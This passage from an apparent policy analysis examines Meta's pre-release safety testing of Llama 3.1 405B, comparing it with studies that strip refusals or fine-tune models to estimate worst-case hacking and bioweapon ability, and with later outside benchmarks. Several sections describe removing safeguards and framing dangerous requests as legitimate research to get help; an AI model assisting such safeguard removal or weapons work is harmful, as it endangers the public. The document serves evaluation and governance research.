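Safety training distorts a test of ability only if the model refuses the tasks in the test. Many tests of dangerous abilities use harmless tasks as substitutes, such as correcting an ordinary laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice computer. A chat model will usually attempt these, so the Center's objection is much weaker for such tests.

How often gpt-oss, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, refused test questions depended on the task. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the safety-trained model never refused their hacking tasks. In biology, it refused often on only one of their four main tests, a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. It scored zero on that test, while a version trained for biology and no longer inclined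 to refuse scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%, so anyone who saw only the zero could have wrongly concluded that the model knew nothing useful.

Meta's weapons study is more like that test than like a programming puzzle. Teams had to plan an entire attack, and many of the obvious questions would have been openly harmful. Harmful answers to weapons prompts were also too rare to measure on Meta's own benchmark. If the teams had the chat model, it probably refused most of their direct requests.

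If the teams tested a version trained to refuse harmful requests, refusals would have reduced the model's help without eliminating it. The teams could still have broken the problem into innocent-looking questions, or used the model to summarise the scientific papers that Meta had loaded into the system. But "no significant uplift" would then partly reflect the safety training, which an attacker could remove. If the teams had a helpful-only version, the Center's main objection fails and the study was a much better test of the model's own abilities. Meta could settle the matter by naming the version, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

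Mowshowitz would count Meta's findings on cyberattacks and weapons only if the testers had a deliberately unsafe version, "and even then only partially", because attackers can also improve the model with better software and further training. But he thought the safeguarded version was the right one for tests meant to help developers avoid embarrassing or unsafe products.

Yet he thought the 405B model was more than 99% likely to be safe enough, because of what people already knew about other models at the level of GPT-4. He doubted only that Meta's tests had shown this, since he thought they would probably have missed a serious danger.

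That is decent evidence about what such models could do, but weaker evidence about what happens when nobody can monitor their users. Mowshowitz was more concerned about the precedent. If Meta kept releasing more capable models, he thought, one would eventually be dangerous, and tests like these might well fail to identify it before the weights were public.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

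The Center's criticism concerns an attacker who removes a model's refusals, making it willing to use abilities it already has. A more ambitious attacker could also train the model on specialised material to make it better at biology or hacking. A helpful-only version is a good stand-in for the first attacker's model, but tests of it may understate what the second attacker's model could do.

Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. Versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%, but had almost the same relevant knowledge.

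The effect of size is especially relevant to Meta's tests. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the 405B model. Larger models were also better at refusing, so the researchers' combined measure of danger stayed roughly flat across sizes with the safeguards in place, but it rose with size once they were removed. A developer who tested only the safeguarded versions could therefore miss how much more dangerous a larger model would be to release if an attacker could remove its safeguards.

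The combined measure is crude:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on the knowledge test

A model with 85% accuracy would score about 0.04 if it answered 5% of dangerous requests and 0.81 if it answered 95%. The accuracy figure comes from mostly harmless questions, so nobody checked whether the answers to the dangerous ones were correct. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure would overstate the danger if models were less accurate on dangerous questions. The measure also doesn't compare the model with the internet, so a twentyfold increase in the score does not mean a twentyfold increase in uplift.

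OpenAI tested for both kinds of modification before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained internal versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They found that overall these versions still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk threshold in both areas.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using a web browser. Further training for hacking made little difference, partly because the original model had not refused those tasks, and partly because it usually failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

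This is mildly encouraging for Meta's weapons study, in which the model already had web search. If the model was also a helpful-only version, the study included the two changes that mattered most in OpenAI's biology tests. But Llama 3.1 may have had more room for improvement than gpt-oss. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, so OpenAI did not expect further training of this kind to produce dramatic gains. Meta had relied mainly on simpler methods for Llama 3.1.

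Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, which few criminals have. Meta used a similar argument to justify leaving malicious retraining out of its tests of a later open model, Code World Model. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But one expert can retrain a model and publish the modified version for others to misuse. The omission may still have had little effect on the scores if the model didn't refuse the test tasks in the first place, though the assumption about attackers doesn't show that.

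### What a test for open weights would have to include

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". For Llama 3.1 405B, the obvious starting point was a version that did not refuse. Meta already had one for the phishing test, so using it in every study of what attackers could do would have taken little extra work.

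A label such as "unmoderated" is not enough, though. Bowen and colleagues make the same complaint about Anthropic, which described test versions of its Claude models as "low-refusal" without defining the term. A developer can solve this by reporting how often the test version still refused the actual tasks. If it almost never refused, readers know that a poor result reflects the model's ability.

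The model also needs good tools and software, which Meta provided in the weapons study but not in the autonomous attack test. The developer should then try training the model further in the dangerous subject, and state the skills and budget it assumes an attacker would have. Repeating a large study with human participants for every modified version would be impractical. The developer could instead use automated tests to check whether the extra training makes a substantial difference, and run another human study only if it does.

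Comparisons with existing models need the same care. Wallace and colleagues compared their specially trained gpt-oss with other companies' open models that had received no such training, and they acknowledge that this understated what the other models could do in the worst case. They also warn against relying on comparisons alone, because a series of open models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can eventually reach a dangerous level.

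Companies that host the model would still find tests of the safeguarded version useful. Bowen and colleagues want developers to publish results both with and without safeguards.

Even a thorough test gives only an estimate of the worst case. OpenAI's training data for hacking included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and its agent software was basic, so attackers may get better results than OpenAI did.

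Meta's stated policy is now closer to this standard. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its rules for advanced models, risk assessments "typically" use a version of the model without safety measures and consider how people might enhance its abilities. Meta also commits to publishing details of its elicitation and the access it gives evaluators. The framework calls for testing with the tools available in the "proposed deployment scenario". For a model with open weights, that scenario has to include tools Meta does not supply and users it cannot monitor.

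## Outside experts, governments and the decision to release

Meta designed nearly all the tests of Llama 3.1 405B, interpreted the results and decided to publish the weights. Outside specialists helped, particularly with the weapons study. But Meta's accounts of the testing mention no one outside the company who could see all the evidence, publish their own conclusions or delay the release. Meta had made voluntary safety commitments to governments, but these gave no government the power to stop the release.

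### Who did the work

| Evidence | Designed by | Run by | Scored by | What Meta published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking experiment | Meta | Meta | Meta's study lead | Group results and one exchange with the model |
| Weapons study | Meta and weapons experts | Meta, with outside help | Specialists in biology, chemistry and operations | The design and conclusion, without figures |
| Phishing simulation | Meta | Meta | A Llama model and four people | Scores and code |
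| Autonomous attack | Meta | Meta | Language models | Scores and code |
| Red teaming | Meta, with inside and outside experts | Meta's red team | Not stated | A description of weaknesses |
| Safety benchmarks | Meta | Meta | Not stated | Charts and relative results |

The hacking experiment involved outsiders the least. Meta's researchers designed it, Meta's employees took part, and the study lead corrected the scores. Hack The Box hosted the target machines, but Wan and colleagues report no role for it in the analysis.

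This arrangement created a conflict of interest, because Meta wanted to release the model and a finding of large uplift would have made the release harder to defend. The conflict doesn't prove that anyone distorted the results. The researchers reported the novices' 22% gain and published a long list of reasons to doubt their own findings. An outside statistician with each participant's scores could have calculated how large an effect was consistent with the data, instead of estimating it from group totals.

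Outsiders can check the automated tests more easily because Meta released the code. But Meta released it on the same day as the weights, too late for any serious flaw that outsiders found in a test to affect this release, though their findings could improve later tests.

### The weapons experts

Outside experts had their largest role in the weapons study. In March 2024, four months before the launch, Meta told a US government agency that it had already engaged outside specialists to support its testing for future large models and help decide which threats to prioritise. It put most emphasis on chemical and biological risks.

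According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, experts in these weapons helped Meta design the study, specialists scored the plans, and Meta "validated" the results with experts before rating the risk as low. Outside knowledge may therefore have influenced every stage of the study. Meta's staff could not easily have judged alone whether a plan to produce a chemical agent was realistic.

But Meta does not make clear which of these people were the "external experts" mentioned in its release-day post, because the technical paper identifies those who scored the plans only by their fields. Meta also does not report whether the same people designed the study, scored the plans and validated the results. If so, the validation was partly a check on their own work.

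"Validated" could also mean that the experts reanalysed the scores, or only that they read a summary and found it plausible. Either way, the paper presents the "low risk" judgement as Meta's own. It does not report whether every expert agreed or whether any could publish a dissent.

Experts can do careful and honest work for a company, but the company usually controls what becomes public, which is a problem for readers. Amazon partly solved this by publishing its later weapons study jointly with Nemesys Insights, so readers know who vouches for the results.

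Meta gave more detail about who tested Llama 2, its previous generation of models. In its March 2024 submission, Meta reported that more than 350 people had taken part in red teaming, including employees, contractors and outside vendors. It also entered Llama 2 in a public exercise at the DEF CON hacking convention in August 2023, where more than 2,500 hackers tested models from several companies. Llama 2 had been released a few weeks earlier, so the exercise could not have affected the decision to publish those weights either.

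### Industry and standards bodies

Meta's release-day post also mentions several organisations that work on AI safety. They include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for companies that build the most advanced models, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. The post also lists MLCommons, the consortium whose hazard categories Meta used in its benchmarks, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

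Meta describes its work with these bodies as developing common definitions, best practices, threat models and evaluations. It does not claim that any of them tested the 405B model or approved its release. In the post, Meta also names Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Databricks as partners that help distribute safety tools with the models.

Bodies such as the Partnership on AI can improve testing even if they never examine a particular model. A shared list of hazards, for example, makes it harder for a company to define risks in a way that excludes an inconvenient one. But these bodies are not independent of their member companies. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, was vice-chair of the partnership's board. Meta also helped to develop the partnership's guidance on releasing models, and recommended that guidance to the US government as a basis for policy.

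### What an independent evaluation would have needed

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful standard for outside testing. It divides what an evaluator needs into access to the model, information about it and time, then combines these into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
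|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask it questions, use a helpful-only version and switch off filters | Basic facts about training data, safeguards and internal results | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Also fine-tune it and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | Also inspect and alter its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

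A category below these levels covers cases where outsiders get no access before release. Evaluators can then test only the public version, so they can't warn the company about a danger before people start using the product.

Wan and colleagues describe no outside evaluator testing the 405B model's hacking abilities before release, so on the public evidence that part of the testing belongs in this lowest category. Meta's weapons study is harder to place. Outside experts helped with it, but Meta does not report whether they could use the model freely, see internal results or design their own tests.

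Charnock and colleagues published this standard 18 months after the release and based it partly on a later European code of practice, so it would be unfair to treat it as a rule that Meta broke. Other companies have fallen short of it too. In 2025, outside evaluators, including the UK's institute, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

However, Meta had less reason than its rivals to restrict outside evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues identify two main drawbacks of more access: the risk of leaking valuable secrets or the model itself, and the demands on a company's staff. The first matters greatly to a company that keeps its weights private, but Meta was about to give its weights away, so a leak shortly before the launch would have done it little commercial harm. A leak would still have mattered for safety, because it would have made the release irreversible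 before testing was complete.

Meta's partners offered services based on the new models from the first day, so some of them had very probably received the weights in advance. Meta could have given an outside evaluator a copy on similar terms, though four weeks of testing might have delayed the launch.

The second level is the most relevant for an open-weight model, because Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable when the public will be able to modify the model.

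An independent test would not necessarily have been better. An outside group with only a chat window and a few days could easily have learned less than Meta's own researchers, who had the weights and a helpful-only version of the model. Charnock and colleagues describe a low-effort way to combine the strengths of internal and outside testing. OpenAI later told the evaluator METR, in a statement METR had sought, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Meta could have made a similar statement to an outside group without publishing anything sensitive.

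The three levels do not cover what evaluators may do with their findings. A group with full access but no right to publish can advise the company, while the public must rely on the company's account of that advice.

### Meta's promises to governments

Meta made three sets of voluntary commitments before it released the 405B model. In the first, made to the White House in July 2023, Meta and six other companies promised internal and external red teaming of their most powerful new models, including for biological and cyber risks. Wan and colleagues cite these commitments as one reason they chose their cybersecurity tests.

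The White House commitments covered models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4. Whether the 405B model qualified is debatable, because it beat GPT-4 on Meta's main benchmarks but only matched it when people compared their responses. If it did, Meta could argue that it kept its promise by consulting outside experts. The commitments did not require those experts to be independent or to publish their findings.

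The companies also promised to protect unreleased weights. Meta told the US government that, until it had finished assessing a model covered by the commitments, it would give access to the weights only to staff who needed it for their work. For a company planning an open release, this helps preserve its choice of whether to release the weights, which a theft before the end of testing would take away.

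At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, Meta was among the companies that supported a plan for governments to help test advanced models before and after release. The plan was a political statement, not a contract, and did not oblige Meta to submit any particular model.

Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months before the release. Signatories promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish a framework explaining how they would do this.

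The Seoul commitments came closest to a rule for stopping a release. Meta published the 405B model's weights before its framework under those commitments was due, so it missed no deadline, but the public had no published Meta threshold against which to judge the test results.

### Whether a government tested the model first

Some of Meta's competitors had already agreed to let the British government test their new models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised this to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak at a meeting in May 2023.

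By January 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested 16 models, including "at least three" advanced models before their launch. TIME names Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these is from Meta, but there may have been others. The US institute signed agreements for early access with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, a month after Meta's release, but this does not rule out an earlier informal arrangement with Meta.

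Meta's release-day post supports the new safety institutes but does not say that either had tested the 405B model or been briefed on it. This omission is some evidence that no government test took place, since a favourable result would have strengthened the post, and both OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned the UK's tests when they launched their models.

Meta does not appear to have publicly relied on a government test when it released the model, but that does not prove that no test took place. The UK institute often keeps its results private, and the public learned that it had tested Gemini Ultra only when TIME reported it, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. A confidential briefing would be even harder for the public to discover.

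A test by the UK institute would have added an outside opinion but would not have certified the model as safe. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks". He thought that, with the access his staff then had, some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies.

The access problem should have been easier to solve for Llama. British officials originally asked the leading companies for their model weights, but the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. The government settled for testing through a chat interface on the companies' own computers. Its testers did not enter classified information, so they used substitutes, such as a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one.

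Meta could have given governments the weights of the 405B model before launch at little commercial cost. A government with the right equipment could then have run the model on secure machines and tested it against classified knowledge of weapons, which might have revealed dangers that Meta's experts could not look for. The UK institute did not yet have the infrastructure and expertise to study the weights, but running a private copy would have been easier. After the release, government institutes could test the model without Meta's permission.

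### What would have stopped the release

Meta's fullest public explanation of how it decided whether to release a model came in its March 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. The NTIA had asked questions about open weights.

Meta wrote that it made each release decision "on a case-by-case basis", largely because fixed procedures soon became outdated. It accepted that not every model should be open and that some highly advanced ones might first go only to researchers. It said the decision should take account of risk assessments and business needs, including the cost of training. So a model could stay private for reasons unrelated to safety.

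Meta had held models back before. It gave only a small group of researchers access to Audiobox, which generates speech and other sound, because of concerns about voice impersonation. It also chose not to release a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. These examples weaken the argument that Meta would have released the 405B model regardless of the test results. They do not show which results would have led Meta to withhold it, since Meta gave no measurable limit for either earlier model.

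The submission contains no such limit for language models. Meta argued that it was "premature" to require particular measurements or benchmarks while experts disagreed about how to measure the risks. It wanted NIST to develop common tests first, which could lead to standard thresholds that help companies decide whether to release a model.

That was a reasonable objection to writing a test into law, because a bad benchmark can give false confidence for years. But Meta could have set a provisional limit for its own use and changed it as the science improved. For example, it could have decided to delay the release if novices using the model became 25% faster at hacking, or if experts rated more of the attack plans as workable.

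Wan and colleagues treated the 405B model's lead at exploiting small programs as incremental progress, and its phishing as no worse than that of other models. Both interpretations may be correct, but Meta never stated how much improvement would have been too much, and without a limit set in advance, almost any result can seem acceptable afterwards.

Meta's position on phishing was especially hard to test. The company had told the NTIA that language models did not necessarily increase the danger from phishing, because the harm occurs only when someone responds to a message, and that the best defences lie elsewhere. If criminals don't need a model to write phishing messages, even a very high score in Meta's simulation might not have counted against the release.

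Meta generally looked for "marginal risk", the extra danger from open weights compared with existing technology and closed models. This avoids blaming a new model for harm that people could already cause. But OpenAI's later warning about a series of small increases in risk applies to this method, because each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Meta may have had a private standard for releasing the model. In its submission, Meta mentions several layers of internal review. The effect size assumed in the weapons study's unpublished power analysis would be the closest thing to a threshold in the 2024 evidence.

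The NTIA published its conclusions on 30 July 2024, a week after the release. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but collect evidence about their risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. This broadly supported Meta's view of the law, but it was not an assessment of the 405B model or its pre-release testing.

### Meta's first published thresholds

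Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February, just before the summit in France. The framework describes catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little training, and the steps that could lead to them. It then assigns a model to one of three levels.

A "moderate" model gives no significant uplift towards any of these steps, and Meta can release it. A "high" model gives significant uplift but does not enable a complete threat scenario, and Meta's instruction is "do not release". A "critical" model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta would stop developing it if the company could not reduce the risk.

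Under the framework, significant uplift would block a release, which answered the question Meta had left open in 2024. But the framework does not define "significant" with a number. Meta explains in a footnote that testing could not yet measure uplift definitively, so senior company leaders would approve the final assessment after experts had considered the evidence.

In the framework, "significant uplift" means a substantial improvement at an important task, which is not the same as a statistically significant improvement. It does not specify how Meta would treat an inconclusive study like the 2024 hacking experiment.

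If Meta had applied these rules to the 405B model, its stated results would have placed the model at the moderate level and led to its release. But the evidence would not have covered everything in the framework. Meta's weapons study involved people with low and moderate skills, while the 2025 framework also includes highly skilled groups producing more dangerous biological weapons. The framework also lists, as a separate threat, carrying out laboratory procedures, which a planning exercise on paper could not test.

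The 2025 framework also changed the baseline for measuring uplift. In 2024 Meta compared against internet access alone, but the framework's control group also has "existing AI models", so a new model is more likely to show no uplift.

### Looser consequences and stricter tests in 2026

Meta replaced the framework in April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. At the high risk level, "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations", and at the critical level, "stop" became "develop with mitigations". Meta records both changes in a log at the end of the new document.

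The new wording is less of a retreat in practice than it sounds. The earlier framework also required Meta to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate, and then allowed its release. The new version keeps that condition and requires Meta to show that the safeguards work before deployment.

This condition could be demanding for open weights. Meta now promises to consider attackers who can retrain the model, so refusals that they can train away should not be enough to make a dangerous model safe to publish. If Meta applies the rule strictly, "deploy with mitigations" may still mean keeping the weights private.

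Meta also lowered the level of danger that triggers its precautions. A model no longer has to "uniquely enable" an attack to cause the greatest concern. It reaches the high level if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. This matters for open models because an attacker can often choose between several similar ones, so no single model uniquely enables the attack.

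Under the second version, Meta first gives a model simple hacking challenges and allows ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower. If it solves at least 75% in any category, Meta tests it on more realistic attacks and treats it as high risk until those tests are complete.

The 405B model would probably have passed this first check. Epoch AI lists it at 8% on Cybench, which Meta gives as an example of a source of simple challenges. If the model had an independent 8% chance of solving each challenge on every attempt, its expected success rate over ten attempts would be

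1 − (1 − 0.08)^10 ≈ 57%

That estimate is generous because, in practice, a model solves some challenges repeatedly and others never, which lowers the total. It is still below 75%, though the model could have done better in one category. The new rules would also require Meta to try specialised training, which could raise the score, before releasing the weights. This calculation is the author's own and covers only one part of the 2026 assessment, but it suggests that a clearer rule might not have changed the decision in 2024. A clearer rule would have let outsiders see how far the model was from the limit.

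| | March 2024 submission | February 2025 framework | April 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Weighing risks, benefits and business needs | Significant uplift | Substantial contribution to a threat |
| If the risk is high | No fixed consequence | Do not release unless the risk falls to moderate | Deploy only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Numerical limits | None | None | Some |
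| Who decides | Not named | Senior company leaders | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |

Meta has promised to publish a "preparedness report" for each major release, with details about evaluators' access and the time and resources spent on testing. For Llama 3.1 405B, those details would have answered many of the questions about the weapons study. Meta can still redact trade secrets, but it has promised to explain its reasons where it can.

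Meta keeps the release decision inside the company. The Chief AI Officer oversees the testing and approves deployment, supported by a Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta's board oversees compliance, and staff can report violations confidentially. Outside experts take part "where appropriate", but the framework gives them no veto or guaranteed right to publish.

Governments have a slightly larger role than before. Meta accepts that planning for some catastrophic risks will "necessarily" involve officials, because only they have the required knowledge. It also plans to give relevant authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of advanced models, "as appropriate". But the framework does not commit Meta to give a government a model before release or to wait for its opinion. The US executive order of June 2026 does not require either step, since the oversight it established is voluntary.

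## What outside researchers found after release

Outside researchers' hacking tests of Llama 3.1 405B mostly fit Meta's conclusion that the model was no breakthrough, although they showed that it could do more than it had in Meta's simulated attack. On biological weapons, two researchers used a very different method and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Meta's.

### Cybench

In a capture-the-flag competition, hackers exploit a weakness in a program or system to find a hidden piece of text called the "flag". *Cybench*, by Zhang, Perry and colleagues, tested eight models on 40 tasks from four of these competitions. Each model worked as an agent, running commands and reading the results. The researchers measured each task's difficulty by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

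| Model | Solved without guidance | Solved with guiding questions | Hardest task solved without guidance (human time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 11 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 11 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 9 minutes |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 9 minutes |

The 405B model's score of 7.5% means it solved three of the 40 tasks. When the researchers broke each task into smaller questions, it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved six. Planning may therefore have been one of the 405B model's main weaknesses, which would also help explain why it made no progress with a valid password in Meta's simulated attack. But three extra tasks are weak evidence, and the model answered only 20.5% of the smaller questions, compared with Claude's 43.9%.

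Refusals do not explain the low score. Zhang, Perry and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version and told the models they were taking part in a cybersecurity challenge. Claude 3 Opus refused five times, and no other model in the study refused.

These results support Meta's view that the model was not a dangerous autonomous hacker. The researchers released their own code partly because their tests "did not reveal significant risks". The 405B model did complete some exploits, though not necessarily impressive ones. For example, the task-by-task data in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* show that it got full marks for unpacking a program file to find the flag, which is much simpler than taking over a company's network.

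### Why the model scored 69% on 3CB

The model did much better on another set of hacking tests. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), from Apart Research, describes 15 original challenges based on a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The challenges include scanning a network for a vulnerable service, finding a password in a long list of old commands and defacing a website.

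The 405B model completed 69% of the challenges, compared with 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73% for GPT-4o. The researchers did not test every model on every challenge, so the percentages may not cover exactly the same challenges.

At first sight, 69% is hard to reconcile with Meta's simulated attack, in which the model never exploited the target. The main difference is the length of the task. Most 3CB challenges test a single technique, while Meta's test required a chain of them. In an invented example, a model has a 69% chance of completing each step, independently of the others:

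chance of completing five steps = 0.69^5 ≈ 16%

chance of completing ten steps = 0.69^10 ≈ 2%

The real chance would probably be lower, because 3CB counts a model as able to complete a challenge if it succeeds once in ten or more attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would meet that standard about 65% of the time with ten attempts. The 69% therefore appears to describe what the model could sometimes do, not how reliably.

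The two tests also cover different skills. Several 3CB challenges involve finding or collecting information, and Meta had likewise found the 405B model good at reconnaissance. The 3CB challenge most like Meta's attack required scanning for a vulnerable service and exploiting it. Only one run in the study succeeded at that challenge, and it used GPT-4o.

Elicitation may explain some of the remaining difference. The 3CB researchers tried several set-ups and kept the best one for each model and challenge. The format in which the 405B model had to write its commands markedly affected its results. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024), an outside test of language models as assistants to human testers, used modified prompts for the 405B model because, with the default prompts of a tool called PentestGPT, it gave very short answers and immediately forgot its tasks. A wider search for good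 instructions might also have improved the model's result in Meta's simulated attack.

3CB weakens any broad claim that the 405B model could not carry out attacks, but its results match Meta's narrower finding that the model was comparable to its leading competitors.

### Brent and McKelvey on biological weapons

Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenged Meta's weapons finding most directly, in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. They concluded that Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. In their view, existing safety assessments underestimated the danger, largely because developers relied on poor benchmarks and assumed that weapons work requires tacit knowledge. RAND published the final version of the paper in December 2025.

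Brent and McKelvey begin with Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and learned largely from the internet, solving practical problems as they arose. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia essay that summarises their argument, they consider his work more complex than the routine handling of animal viruses. They also point to scientists' efforts to write down the steps for constructing viruses. A language model can pass on this knowledge if people can put it into words.

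They then list "elements of success" in a weapons project, such as acquiring materials and performing technical procedures. To test whether the three models could explain these elements, they talked with each model and documented the guidance they received. They also argue that a user can get help by presenting a dangerous project as legitimate research. If so, the released chat model's refusals are a weak barrier even before anyone removes them.

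Meta's study compared teams with and without a model, while Brent and McKelvey asked whether the models' guidance was accurate. Both findings could be true, because a model can give accurate instructions that a determined person could also find online.

Breivik succeeded using the internet more than a decade before these models existed. His case suggests that an amateur can do difficult technical work without a teacher, but not that a chatbot would have made him more likely to succeed. It is also only one case, chosen because he succeeded, so it doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed.

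Another objection is that the researchers held the conversations themselves. A novice might ask worse questions or fail to notice a wrong answer, and nobody in this exercise had to carry out the instructions. The 2026 laboratory trial with 153 novices shows how much these differences can matter.

### What happened when novices did the laboratory work

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave participants eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to work on tasks that stood in for making a virus. Participants got safety training but no instruction in the laboratory methods. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

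| | Meta's weapons study | Brent and McKelvey | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was measured | Quality of written attack plans | Accuracy of the models' guidance | Success at laboratory tasks |
| Who used the models | Two-person teams | The researchers | 77 novices |
| Internet-only group | Yes | No | 76 novices |
| Included Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main result | No significant uplift, without figures | Accurate guidance | 5.2% completed the main tasks with AI, 6.6% without |

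The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group did, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. This is good evidence that a capable model does not necessarily make its user equally capable.

The trial also gives Brent and McKelvey some support. Nine novices completed the main tasks without a human teacher, so a lack of hands-on experience does not always stop people. But five of the nine had only the internet, so it is again unclear how much AI adds. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them successfully grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059).

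AI helped much more with the written problems set by Zhang and colleagues. On one virology problem-solving test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% with the internet alone. This result fits Brent and McKelvey's claim that models can supply useful knowledge in words, but it does not show that Llama 3.1 405B gave the same advantage.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) agree with sceptics that text-based trials such as Meta's miss hands-on skill. But they suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of this skill, and they note that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. They found that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, mainly because the tests were so uninformative either way.

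Brent and McKelvey's work therefore gives good reason to doubt that the 405B model lacked dangerous knowledge. It does not refute Meta's claim about uplift, because that claim compares the model with the internet.

### The AILuminate grade

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades the instruction-tuned 405B model "Good" for safety, the middle of five grades. The grade comes from AILuminate, a test of whether chat models give harmful answers. MLCommons launched the test in English on 4 December 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

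The test covers 12 kinds of harm, including child sexual exploitation, weapons and unqualified medical advice. The official version uses 12,000 private prompts per language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* A group of AI models judges the answers, and the grade depends on how many answers break the rules compared with a reference system. That reference combines the results of the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

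A "Good" model gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating answers as the reference. If the reference gave violating answers to 4% of prompts, the "Good" range would be 2% to 6%, so one "Good" model could give three times as many violating answers as another. GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B also got "Good". Two Claude 3.5 models and Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B got "Very Good".

The MLCommons results support Meta's claim that the chat model's safeguards were competitive, and they name the competitors, which Meta's own comparison did not. Adding a filter might have improved the 405B model's grade. Mistral Large rose from "Fair" to "Good" when MLCommons tested it with output moderation, and the entry for the 405B model mentions no such filter.

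The 405B model also got an overall grade of "Good" in French, but that grade can still allow many harmful answers. The boundaries on MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* imply that, for weapons prompts, "Good" covers rates of about 15% to 45% violating answers. The overall grade does not reveal the model's rate in that category, and the range is so wide that the label cannot replace a published failure rate.

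The AILuminate test uses single prompts, so it does not cover the long conversations in which Meta's red team found more failures. MLCommons also warns that a good result does not mean a model is safe. The test was not fully independent of the industry, since Meta employees belonged to the group that developed it, according to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*. The grade also does not measure what the model can do once someone removes its refusals, as FAR.AI did.

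### The government pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes jointly tested the 405B model as a trial of their methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the aim as exploring problems of method, not producing "novel or safety-oriented results". The institutes used school mathematics problems, a reading test and a set of questions in 14 languages, none of which measures help with hacking or weapons. The exercise therefore does not amount to government approval of the model.

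The comparison is useful because it shows how much the institutes' scores differed for the same model. On the mathematics problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to show its reasoning.

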